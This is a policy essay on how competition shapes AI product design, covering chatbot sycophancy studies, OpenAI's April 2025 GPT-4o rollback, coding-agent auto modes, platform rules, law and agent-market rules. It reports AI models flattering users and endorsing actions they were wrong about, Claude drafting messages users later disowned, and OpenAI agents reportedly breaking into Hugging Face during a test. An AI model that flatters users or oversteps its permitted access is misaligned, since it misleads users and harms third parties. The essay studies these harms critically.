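Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. When the forum had judged the poster wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

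The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either justified their behaviour or criticised it. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves as 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9% better and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Across the three experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% better.

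This is good evidence that people prefer agreement to criticism, but a redesigned chatbot would not have to criticise everybody. In the preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the critical chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". There was no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral answers as agreement. A tactful chatbot that asks about the other person's side might be as well liked as a flattering one. Participants' stated intention to return is also weaker evidence than a record of who came back.

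Two simple remedies failed in the experiments. Making the answers less warm and humanlike did not reduce their effect on people's judgment, and neither did telling people that the answers came from an AI. A vendor that wants to reduce the harm therefore has to change the chatbot's advice, which is what users liked.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar preference in ordinary use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The study searched for conversations in which Claude could leave users with false beliefs, make moral judgments for them or take over their personal decisions. In one pattern, Claude wrote romantic messages word for word, with instructions on when to send them. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations studied.

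The researchers analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Buçinca and colleagues' experiment on AI advice had also found that people who liked a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

Users who choose to rate a conversation may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. The pattern also changed when there were signs of actual harm, though users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they had not noticed. Ratings were well below average where users had acted against their own values or adopted judgments that were not really theirs. These users often expressed regret, and some wrote "it wasn't me" after sending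 messages that Claude had drafted.

This qualifies the third premise, since harm does put users off when they notice it and connect it with the product. Harm to other people may not, and those people do not rate the chatbot. Cheng and colleagues examined messages that participants had written to the other person in a dispute. Among participants who had received critical answers from the chatbot, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreeable answers.

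High ratings also do not automatically lead to harmful training. Companies often use a preference model, which predicts what people would rate highly, to decide which answers to reinforce. Sharma and colleagues used one of these models to score 32 possible answers to each of 360 invented prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring answers barely changed the share that were disempowering. Anthropic had trained this model to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so a company seems to have some choice over how far users' immediate preferences shape its product.

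### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic and withdrew it within days. The company published two accounts of the episode, and the New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. The accounts agree on the main events, but most of the evidence about internal disagreements comes from the Times.

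OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because users had responded well.

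OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version. The company described the launch as "the wrong call". Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported that, according to four employees, users of the winning version, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back every day. The rate at which people returned had become an important measure for the team in charge of ChatGPT. Another team, responsible for the chatbot's tone, warned that HH prolonged conversations and praised users too much. Staff discussed the sycophancy in a dedicated chat channel, but the company released HH anyway.

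Up to this point, the case closely fits the first premise, because OpenAI released the version that users preferred in tests, despite objections from its own staff. But after the release, ChatGPT's most vocal users complained that the flattery was absurd, and OpenAI withdrew that version. The test users may not have had time to tire of the praise, or the people who complained may have been a minority. Either way, the company responded to public embarrassment as well as to measured preferences.

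The rollback was only a partial correction. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, called GG, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. The company did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A firm may keep a harmful feature that nobody particularly wants if removing it would also mean losing useful ones.

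A test of average satisfaction can also miss serious harm to a few people. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though ChatGPT did not necessarily cause them. In a test with 10,000 users, that would be about seven people, and the average rating would hardly change even if an update harmed all of them.

### The growth target and what followed

In its published accounts of the April update, OpenAI blamed its own training and testing, not its rivals. The evidence of competitive pressure is more direct for October 2025. OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default model in August. GPT-5 was less validating, and psychiatrists who compared it with GPT-4o found it better at detecting mental health problems. Some users complained that it was cold.

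According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in October. Four employees with access to OpenAI's internal messages said Turley had written that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. The goals in a linked memo included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

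OpenAI's growth target could conflict with ChatGPT users' interests, though it does not prove that the company made ChatGPT less safe to meet it. A company spokesperson said that OpenAI tracks whether people return because this shows that the product is useful. But in a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study does not show that heavy use caused these outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may use ChatGPT more, but it gives companies a reason not to assume that more use means people are better off.

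In mid-October, Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and would relax some restrictions. Users could now choose a personality for the chatbot, such as "candid" or "friendly". Offering a choice may be a reasonable compromise between warmth and safety, but it also lets those who most want a flattering companion look for one.

Competition intensified in December, after Google released its Gemini 3 model. Fortune (2025), citing The Information, reported that Altman had declared a "Code Red" to put more resources into improving ChatGPT, and that OpenAI would delay its advertising plans. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that Altman also wanted to pause side projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks. The advertising delay suggests that competition can also discourage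 a company from adding features that users may dislike.

Altman also wanted to make "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, citing a Wall Street Journal report. Futurism took this to mean boosting engagement even at the risk of more sycophancy. That reading is possible, given the role user ratings played in April, but OpenAI had also promised after the rollback to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would be a better use of such signals.

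OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when GPT-5 came out but soon restored it for paying subscribers. It explained that some of them had needed more time to move tasks such as developing creative ideas to another model (OpenAI, 2026). It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. More than 21,000 people signed a petition to keep the model (Small, 2026), and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users who tried to recreate it.

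These users were a small share of ChatGPT's total. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. With about 800 million weekly users, that would be at most 800,000 people a day. The figure understates the model's appeal, because most users could not select it without a subscription. Still, it shows why a redesign team should measure how many customers leave as well as how strongly they object.

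In February 2026, The Decoder reported that Altman had told staff that ChatGPT, which no longer used GPT-4o as its default, was again growing by more than 10% a month. OpenAI has also said that its daily and weekly user numbers had reached new highs. This is evidence that a chatbot can be less flattering without failing. But OpenAI had also released new models and let users choose the chatbot's personality, so we can't tell from this growth how many users the safer design gained or lost.

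### Automatic modes in coding agents

In coding agents, competition may reduce one harm while increasing another. Their makers have moved from asking people to approve each action towards automatic checks, citing both safety and speed. The makers of Claude Code and Cursor both argue that frequent approval prompts slow work down and that people stop reading them. In Anthropic's test, Claude Code's auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did.

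Most Claude Code users had already switched off at least some of the prompts, so without auto mode, many would have had an agent that ran commands with hardly any checks. This supports the first premise because the makers adapted their products to what customers were already doing.

The move also fits the two-firm model. A tool that saves time and stops an agent from deleting the customer's own files is easy to sell, while customers gain little from paying staff to stay involved in decisions.

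It is unclear how much of this move was due to competition. Anthropic and Cursor sell rival products and make similar arguments, which is consistent with competitive pressure. But a company without rivals would also have good reason to replace prompts that customers ignored and that caught few dangerous commands. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how many customers had left, or threatened to leave, for a tool that interrupted them less.

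### Safer designs that survived

The rollback of HH is an exception to the fourth premise, because within three days a threat to OpenAI's reputation outweighed a measured gain in daily use. Concern for reputation led to a quick correction because any user could recognise the flattery. It is likely to be less effective against harms that are hard to see. For example, if a clerk approves an invoice without reading it, the small supplier who loses money may never learn why.

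Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, accepted a lower score on a hacking test to limit misuse of its model. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training before release, which lowered the score from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have had.

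Despite its reduced hacking ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro led models with publicly available weights on a broad performance index in early December, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). This is evidence against the strong claim that competition prevents a firm from giving up any capability unless its rivals do too. But the index does not measure whether Moonshot kept its customers. Most buyers probably do not choose a model for its ability to attack computers, so Moonshot may have found a precaution that lost it few sales. A score of 81% also means the model still has considerable hacking ability, and anyone who downloads the weights can try to train the missing skills back in.

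WhatsApp's forwarding limits have lasted much longer. The company has tightened them since 2018, although users evidently liked forwarding messages. Few people will leave a messaging app that all their friends use just because it limits forwarding, so WhatsApp could make this change even if its competitors didn't. A new office agent with no established customers would have much less protection against losing users to competitors.

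Clear examples of firms that gained customers because of a safer design are harder to find. Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety-focused company, had annualised revenue of more than $65 billion in August 2026, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026). But the article links Anthropic's rise to Claude Code's popularity with developers, and quotes Altman blaming OpenAI's mistakes in product direction and research. Some business customers may have chosen Anthropic because they trusted it more, but revenue figures cannot separate that reason from the others.

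A proper test of the conclusion must measure what happens when one firm redesigns its system and its rivals are free to respond. The office agent's vendor could run such a test by introducing the careful approval screen in a randomly chosen half of its sales regions and announcing the change so that rivals could react.

Suppose, with invented figures, that over a year 7% of customers leave for rivals in the regions with the new screen and 2% leave elsewhere. The redesign would then have driven away about 5% of the vendor's customers, less than the 8% loss at which it would stop paying for itself. The vendor should also compare sales to new customers in the two sets of regions, because a slower screen may deter firms that have not yet bought any agent.

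## Making a redesign hold: platform rules, law and market rules

If a careful design drives away too many of a vendor's customers, someone other than the vendor has to keep it in place. A platform owner, a legislature, a court or a market operator can do this. Each can bind more firms than one vendor can, but firms find ways around each of them.

### Six places to fix a requirement

| Where the requirement sits | Who can impose it | Whom it binds | How people get round it |
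|---|---|---|---|
| One product | The vendor | The vendor's own customers | Customers switch it off or buy a rival product |
| A platform | The platform's owner | Every developer who builds on the platform | Developers find another technical route, or the owner exempts its own products |
| An industry standard | A standards body, if buyers, insurers or lawmakers insist on the standard | Firms that need the certificate | Firms follow the wording but not the purpose, or drag out the drafting |
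| A law | A legislature, with a regulator to enforce it | Every vendor that sells in the territory | Vendors design products to fall outside the definitions, or lobby for delay |
| Liability | A court, after somebody sues | The defendant, and firms that fear being next | Firms settle, or rely on the harm being hard to trace |
| The rules of a market | Whoever runs or regulates the market | Everyone who trades there | Traders move to another market |

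Measures with a wider reach usually take longer to put in place. The vendor of the hypothetical office agent could start showing the invoice on its approval screen next week, while a law requiring every vendor to do so might take years.

### Apple's rule on tracking

Apple's App Tracking Transparency, introduced in April 2021, shows how a platform rule can change a default. Previously, apps could track anyone who had not opted out. Now an app on an iPhone or iPad must show a prompt, largely written by Apple, before it may use the identifier that lets companies recognise the same device across apps. App developers work at what Jacobs and colleagues call the periphery of a platform, and few could afford to leave. Up to 60% of app publishers' turnover depends on Apple's distribution infrastructure, according to PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026).

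Most users refused. PPC Land reports that 11% to 15% agreed soon after the launch and cites an industry average of 38% for early 2026, but these figures come from different sources and may not be comparable. *Digital Platforms Implement Privacy Centric Policies* (Kesler, 2022) cites reports that Facebook lost $10 billion in advertising revenue in the following year and that app developers' revenues fell by at least 15% to 20%.

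The change also hurt other businesses. In *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*, Aridor, Che and colleagues (2025) found that people clicked 37% less often on the type of Meta advertisement that the rule affected most. Online sellers moved spending from Meta to Google, but revenue at those that had relied most on Meta still fell by 8% to 40% relative to less exposed firms, depending on the method of estimation. Smaller sellers bore most of the loss.

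Google avoided Meta's abrupt losses partly because Apple's rule does not cover what a company observes on its own services. UCLA Anderson Review explains that Google can still follow people across search, YouTube, maps and email without Apple's identifier. The rule made one kind of tracking much harder and gave an advantage to companies that did not need it. A rule for AI agents could have a similar effect if it covered only one route to an action. For example, if it required approval for payments but not for changes to a supplier's bank details, an agent could still redirect money without approval.

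Apple could impose the rule at little cost to itself because, although it often takes a commission when people pay for an app, it generally gets no share of the app's advertising revenue. A company that supplies language models and charges for each step an agent takes would have less reason to make agents pause.

Competition authorities objected to how Apple treated its own advertising. Apple does not combine data from different companies for its advertisements, so it asked for consent with a separate prompt instead of the tracking prompt. In 2025, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, took the preliminary view that Apple might be favouring itself. The prompt for other companies' apps showed a warning hand and used the word "tracking", while Apple's own prompt used the phrase "personalised advertising" and, in the authority's view, steered people towards agreeing.

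France fined Apple €150 million in March 2025. In December the Italian Competition Authority (2025) fined it €98.6 million for abusing a dominant position. The German case ended in August 2026 without a fine or a finding that Apple had broken the law. Apple rejected the authority's assessment but promised to remove the hand and the word "tracking", to align the two prompts more closely, and to give publishers up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data. An independent trustee will supervise these commitments for seven years. They bind Apple only in Germany, though Reuters reported that the changes will apply in almost all EU countries (*Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says*). ZAW (2026), which represents the German advertising industry and so has an interest in the outcome, believes that affected companies now have grounds to claim damages.

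The German authority accepted that Apple may protect users more than the law requires, and objected only to rules that favor Apple's products over its competitors'. A model supplier that wants every office agent to use a careful approval screen should therefore put the same screen on its own agent. The dispute over the hand symbol also shows that two prompts can both ask for consent and still steer people toward opposite choices, so a requirement to "ask the user first" does little unless it also specifies the prompt's details.

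### Laws that reach into design

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Under the wording reproduced by activeMind.legal, overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, override it, stop the system safely and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

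The duty does not apply yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules days before many were due to start. They will apply from December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and education, and from August 2028 to AI built into products that other safety laws already regulate. The rules probably would not cover the office agent at all, because paying suppliers is not a listed use.

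One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A high-risk system that follows the official standards counts as complying with the law unless someone shows otherwise, so companies want to see the standards before they build. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026). They published the first one, on quality management, in October 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the amendment only postponed the problem, because it left in place demands on high-risk systems that she considers excessive.

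The oversight duty will be hard to enforce even with more time. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is hard to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers understand a system's limits well enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the law focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and neglects design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a clerk who understands automation bias may still have only 20 minutes to check 200 payments. It would be easier to test whether clerks catch a required share of planted false invoices, though the regulator would have to set that share.

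The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025. It covers AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, or exploits vulnerabilities such as age or disability to do so, in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban could cover a chatbot that persuades a vulnerable person to hand over their savings. It would be harder to apply to a chatbot whose flattery slightly worsens the quarrels of millions of users, because the harm to each user may be too small to count as significant.

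The EU has applied its Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, to product design in more detail. In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke this law. It cited endless scrolling, automatic playback, push notifications and personalised recommendations, and considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. TikTok disputed the finding. The Commission's approach fits the evidence on structural harm fairly well, because it covers both the features that make long use easy and the tools meant to help users resist them.

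California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, is lighter and took effect in January 2026. Operators of chatbots designed for social relationships must tell users that they are talking to software whenever a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

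### Whether reminders work

The evidence gives little reason to expect much from such reminders. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattering advice was no less persuasive when people knew it came from an AI, and TikTok's time-limit prompt barely reduced teenagers' use. Neither finding comes from a test of California's reminder, which might help a few users in serious trouble without changing the average.

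The three-hour interval also means that a teenager who talks to a chatbot for two hours every evening, or 14 hours a week, may never see a reminder to take a break. Operators could show the reminder more often, but that risks the same fatigue that repeated approval prompts cause.

Apple's tracking prompt had a much larger effect because it changed what happened when people did nothing. An app could not use the identifier until the user agreed, whereas a teenager can dismiss a reminder and continue the conversation. Lawmakers who want a similar effect could require a chatbot to end each session after a set time, so that the user has to start a new one to continue. That would interfere more with users' choices than a reminder does, so it would need a stronger justification.

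### Suing over a design

Courts can penalise a harmful design even if no law describes it. On 14 October 2026 eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, after Florida did so in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

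California sued OpenAI in November over a different kind of harm. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state alleges the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The courts may reject the state's allegations.

Even an unsuccessful suit can make a safer design more attractive, since defending a case is expensive and embarrassing. But liability works best when a lawyer can identify a victim and a cause, as when a family sues over a death. It is hard for anyone to sue over a profession's failure to train beginners, and a supplier who loses $500 to a wrongly rejected invoice would spend more than that on a lawyer. State attorneys general can partly solve this problem because they can sue on behalf of many people at once.

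### The race for trading speed

Stock exchanges are the best-analysed example of an industry that has kept a harmful design although economists have proposed a better one. Most exchanges use a continuous order book, which processes buy and sell orders one at a time in the order they arrive. Trading firms post prices at which they are willing to trade. When public news changes a share's value, a firm with an outdated price tries to cancel it, while all its fast rivals try to trade at that price first, a practice traders call sniping.

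*The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* (Budish, 2023) shows why equal speed does not protect a firm with an outdated price. If *N* equally fast firms see the news at the same moment, that firm tries to cancel its price while the other *N* − 1 try to snipe it, meaning they try to trade at the old price first. The firm loses with probability (*N* − 1)/*N*, or five times in six if there are six firms. Firms will therefore pay a great deal for a tiny lead. In 2010 Spread Networks invested $300 million in a cable between New York and Chicago that cut a message's round-trip time from 16 thousandths of a second to 13. Faster connections soon made the cable obsolete, and traders now measure the race in millionths and even billionths of a second.

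Investors pay for the race, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a firm that is too slow to cancel its offers in time will sell a share for *h* cents more than its true value and buy one for *h* cents less. In one day, 90 investors each trade one share with the firm, and ten pieces of news each move the share's value by 10 cents. The firm earns 90*h* cents from the investors and loses 10 − *h* cents to a sniper after each piece of news. It breaks even when 90*h* = 10(10 − *h*), so *h* is 1. Each investor pays an extra cent, and snipers receive all 90 cents.

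In 2015, Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent batch auctions as a remedy. The exchange would collect the orders that arrive in a very short interval and match them at a single price. A firm with an outdated price would usually have time to cancel it before the auction, and traders who wanted to buy would have to offer a better price instead of arriving first.

Sniping races cost investors a lot in total but little individually. In *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) cite estimates that these races generate about 20% of trading volume and reduce liquidity, the ease of trading at a good price, by 17% to 33%. Investors lose roughly 0.005% of what they trade, which is 50 cents on a $10,000 trade but about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. Budish and colleagues speculate that large investors have not set up a better exchange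 themselves because each loses so little. Trading firms and exchanges each have far more at stake.

### Why exchanges keep the worse design

American exchanges earn very little from trading itself. Any exchange can trade any listed stock, and regulations make it easy to find and use the best price on any exchange. This competition has pushed the average fee down to about a hundredth of a cent per share for each side of a trade. Exchanges make more money by selling speed. They charge firms to receive data sooner and to place computers beside the exchange's own. Only Nasdaq, for example, can sell a place next to Nasdaq's computers. Budish and colleagues estimate that the three main exchange groups earned $675 million to $790 million from speed in 2015, and perhaps twice that in 2022.

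Their model compares what exchanges would earn under each design:

| How many exchanges use batch auctions | What those exchanges earn | What the other exchanges earn |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | Income from selling speed |
| One | High profits from trading fees | Nothing |
| Several | Nothing | Nothing |

The first exchange to switch would win customers, because traders would get better prices there. It could charge a fee until another exchange copied it. Competition would then push the fee back to zero, and exchanges could no longer sell speed.

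Suppose, with invented figures, that an exchange earns $10 million a year from speed. At a discount rate of 5%, with the first payment due now, that income is worth $210 million if it lasts for ever. If the exchange switched, it would give up that income but earn $120 million a year until rivals copied it. One year without imitators would be too short to justify switching, but two years would be worth about $234 million, which is enough. Budish and colleagues calculate, more roughly but with real data, that one or two years of protection from imitators might be enough.

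Unlike a firm in the earlier two-firm model, an exchange that redesigned alone would gain customers rather than lose them. But every exchange would be worse off once they had all redesigned, so an exchange that expects its rivals to follow quickly has good reason not to start.

Events so far fit this explanation. Only the Chicago Stock Exchange proposed a complete solution, and it had a very small share of trading and little income from speed to lose. Its 2017 plan would have delayed some requests slightly so that firms could cancel outdated prices. Larger exchanges opposed it. The group that owns the New York Stock Exchange then bought the Chicago exchange and withdrew the proposal in 2018. A single case can't prove the model right, but it shows that a dominant firm can remove a better design by buying the company that proposed it.

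A regulator could require batch auctions. Budish and colleagues accept that this would work but favour a smaller measure, which they call a push, to make it worthwhile for one exchange to adopt them first. The push could be a temporary ban on imitation, like the one American regulators already apply to some drugs that nobody can patent, or a cheaper and more predictable approval process. One new exchange raised more than $100 million before regulators approved it.

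### Where the comparison with AI fails

A push works for exchanges because traders themselves lose money to sniping and would benefit immediately from better prices, so they would choose the better design once somebody offered it. Most of the people harmed by the office agent never choose it, so two years of protection from imitators would be worth little to a vendor whose careful screen drives customers away. A push would be more useful against harm that buyers bear themselves, such as payments on forged invoices.

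Switching is also much harder in AI than in share trading. A share is the same on every exchange, and software can instantly send each order to the best price, but a firm cannot change office agents for each payment. Even an agent that buyers would prefer might therefore spread slowly.

Economists could also measure the monetary harm from sniping and had a specific remedy, but researchers have no such measure or remedy for most structural harms from AI. American exchanges already need a regulator's approval to change their rules, whereas most software vendors can change an approval screen without asking anyone.

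The exchange case still suggests that a redesign team can usefully ask who earns money from the flaw. If the office agent's vendor charges extra for faster processing, a slower and more careful product would reduce that income. Vendors in this position may all resist a common rule, even if their customers would prefer the new design.

### Rules for markets of AI agents

Some researchers want to set market rules for AI agents before a harmful design becomes profitable. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider a future in which many agents trade and divide up work. They propose running agents in a controlled market whose rules limit the harm the agents can do together, rather than relying only on each agent to behave well.

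One of the proposed rules is a circuit breaker, which slows or stops activity when it becomes dangerous, as stock exchanges do when prices fall too fast. It might react to a sudden rise in transactions between agents, or to one group of agents taking over a scarce resource. It could first raise the cost of transactions or limit the speed of particular agents. In an emergency, the operator could pause all non-essential activity until people had found the cause. A circuit breaker could stop a rapid chain of errors, but not slow harms such as the loss of skills, because these never cause a sudden spike.

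Taxes may suit slow harms better. A Pigouvian tax is a charge equal to the harm an action does to others. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a shared database that agents search for information. An agent that fills it with repetitive text makes everyone's searches slower and less accurate, so the operator could charge a high fee for text that is 95% redundant and a low one for new and verifiable information. Tomašev and colleagues also discuss very small taxes on every interaction between agents, which would discourage floods of messages that cost the sender almost nothing, but they acknowledge that such taxes have risks.

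A tax on unread payment decisions could make the office agent's customers take account of harm to their suppliers. Suppose an unread decision has a one in 1,000 chance of costing a supplier $500, an expected harm of 50 cents, and reading the invoice costs the firm $1 of a clerk's time. If the tax equals the expected harm, the firm would pay the 50 cents and skip the invoice, which is cheaper overall. If the chance of the same loss were one in 100, the tax would be $5 and the firm would have the invoice read. Clerks would then read the invoices where reading does the most good, provided that somebody could estimate the risks and tell whether a clerk had really read an invoice.

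To keep careful agents from losing business to cheaper, careless ones, Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more. They would also require agents to deposit money before taking on high-stakes work, and to forfeit it if an independent AI overseer found that they had acted maliciously or negligently. They concede that it is not always possible to estimate the costs and risks of complex tasks in advance.

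Nobody has tried these proposals at scale. Their main weakness is that the operator can enforce the rules only inside the market. Agents are useful because they can act in the outside world, but each connection to it is also a way around the rules. If taxes and checks became expensive, users might send their agents to a market that has neither. The American rules for stock exchanges avoid much of this problem because they cover every exchange in the country.

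### Calls from the companies themselves

Some leaders of AI companies have asked for limits that would bind them all. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require outside testing and perhaps a 60- to 90-day wait before a much stronger model helps build the next one. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain.

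A company may support a common rule because it wants joint restraint or because the rule would burden smaller rivals, so its support alone does not show which motive it has. Competition authorities examined whom Apple's prompt restricted, and it helps to examine each part of the plan in the same way. A waiting period for much stronger models would mainly delay the leading companies. Compulsory assessments could be a heavier burden for a new competitor with fewer staff, unless the law exempted smaller developers.

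### Whether small fixes weaken support for larger ones

A modest redesign could do harm if it persuaded people that they no longer needed a law. The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein make this argument in *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2023). They distinguish policies that try to change individual behaviour within an existing system (the i-frame) from policies that change the system's rules and incentives (the s-frame). They argue that researchers' focus on the first kind has produced disappointing results and drawn attention and support away from the second. Companies that oppose regulation have encouraged this focus, as the oil company BP did when it promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint.

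The best direct evidence comes from climate policy. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) found that people were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a policy that enrolled households in green energy by default. The green default seemed to solve the problem at little cost. But the effect disappeared when the researchers told people how little the default would achieve.

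Other researchers doubt that the effect is common. Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, found that a focus on personal environmental behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy and sometimes increased it. Cass Sunstein, who helped popularise nudges, argues in *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2023) that objections of this kind are sometimes right but often lack evidence. Governments can also adopt both kinds of policy, as many do by taxing cigarettes and requiring warnings on the packets.

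These studies measured people's opinions about climate policy, so they are weak evidence about how legislators will respond to a redesigned AI product. Chater and Loewenstein's suspicion about motives has some support in the technology industry, since TikTok judged its screen-time tool partly by whether press coverage improved trust in the company. Their distinction also applies to laws. California requires every operator to provide its reminder, but the reminder leaves the chatbot unchanged and relies on teenagers to resist it.

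Hagmann and colleagues' result suggests that a company redesigning its system alone can take the simple precaution of publishing what the redesign fails to do. If the office agent's vendor reports the faulty payments that clerks still miss as well as the extra ones they catch, a legislator is less likely to conclude that the problem has been solved.
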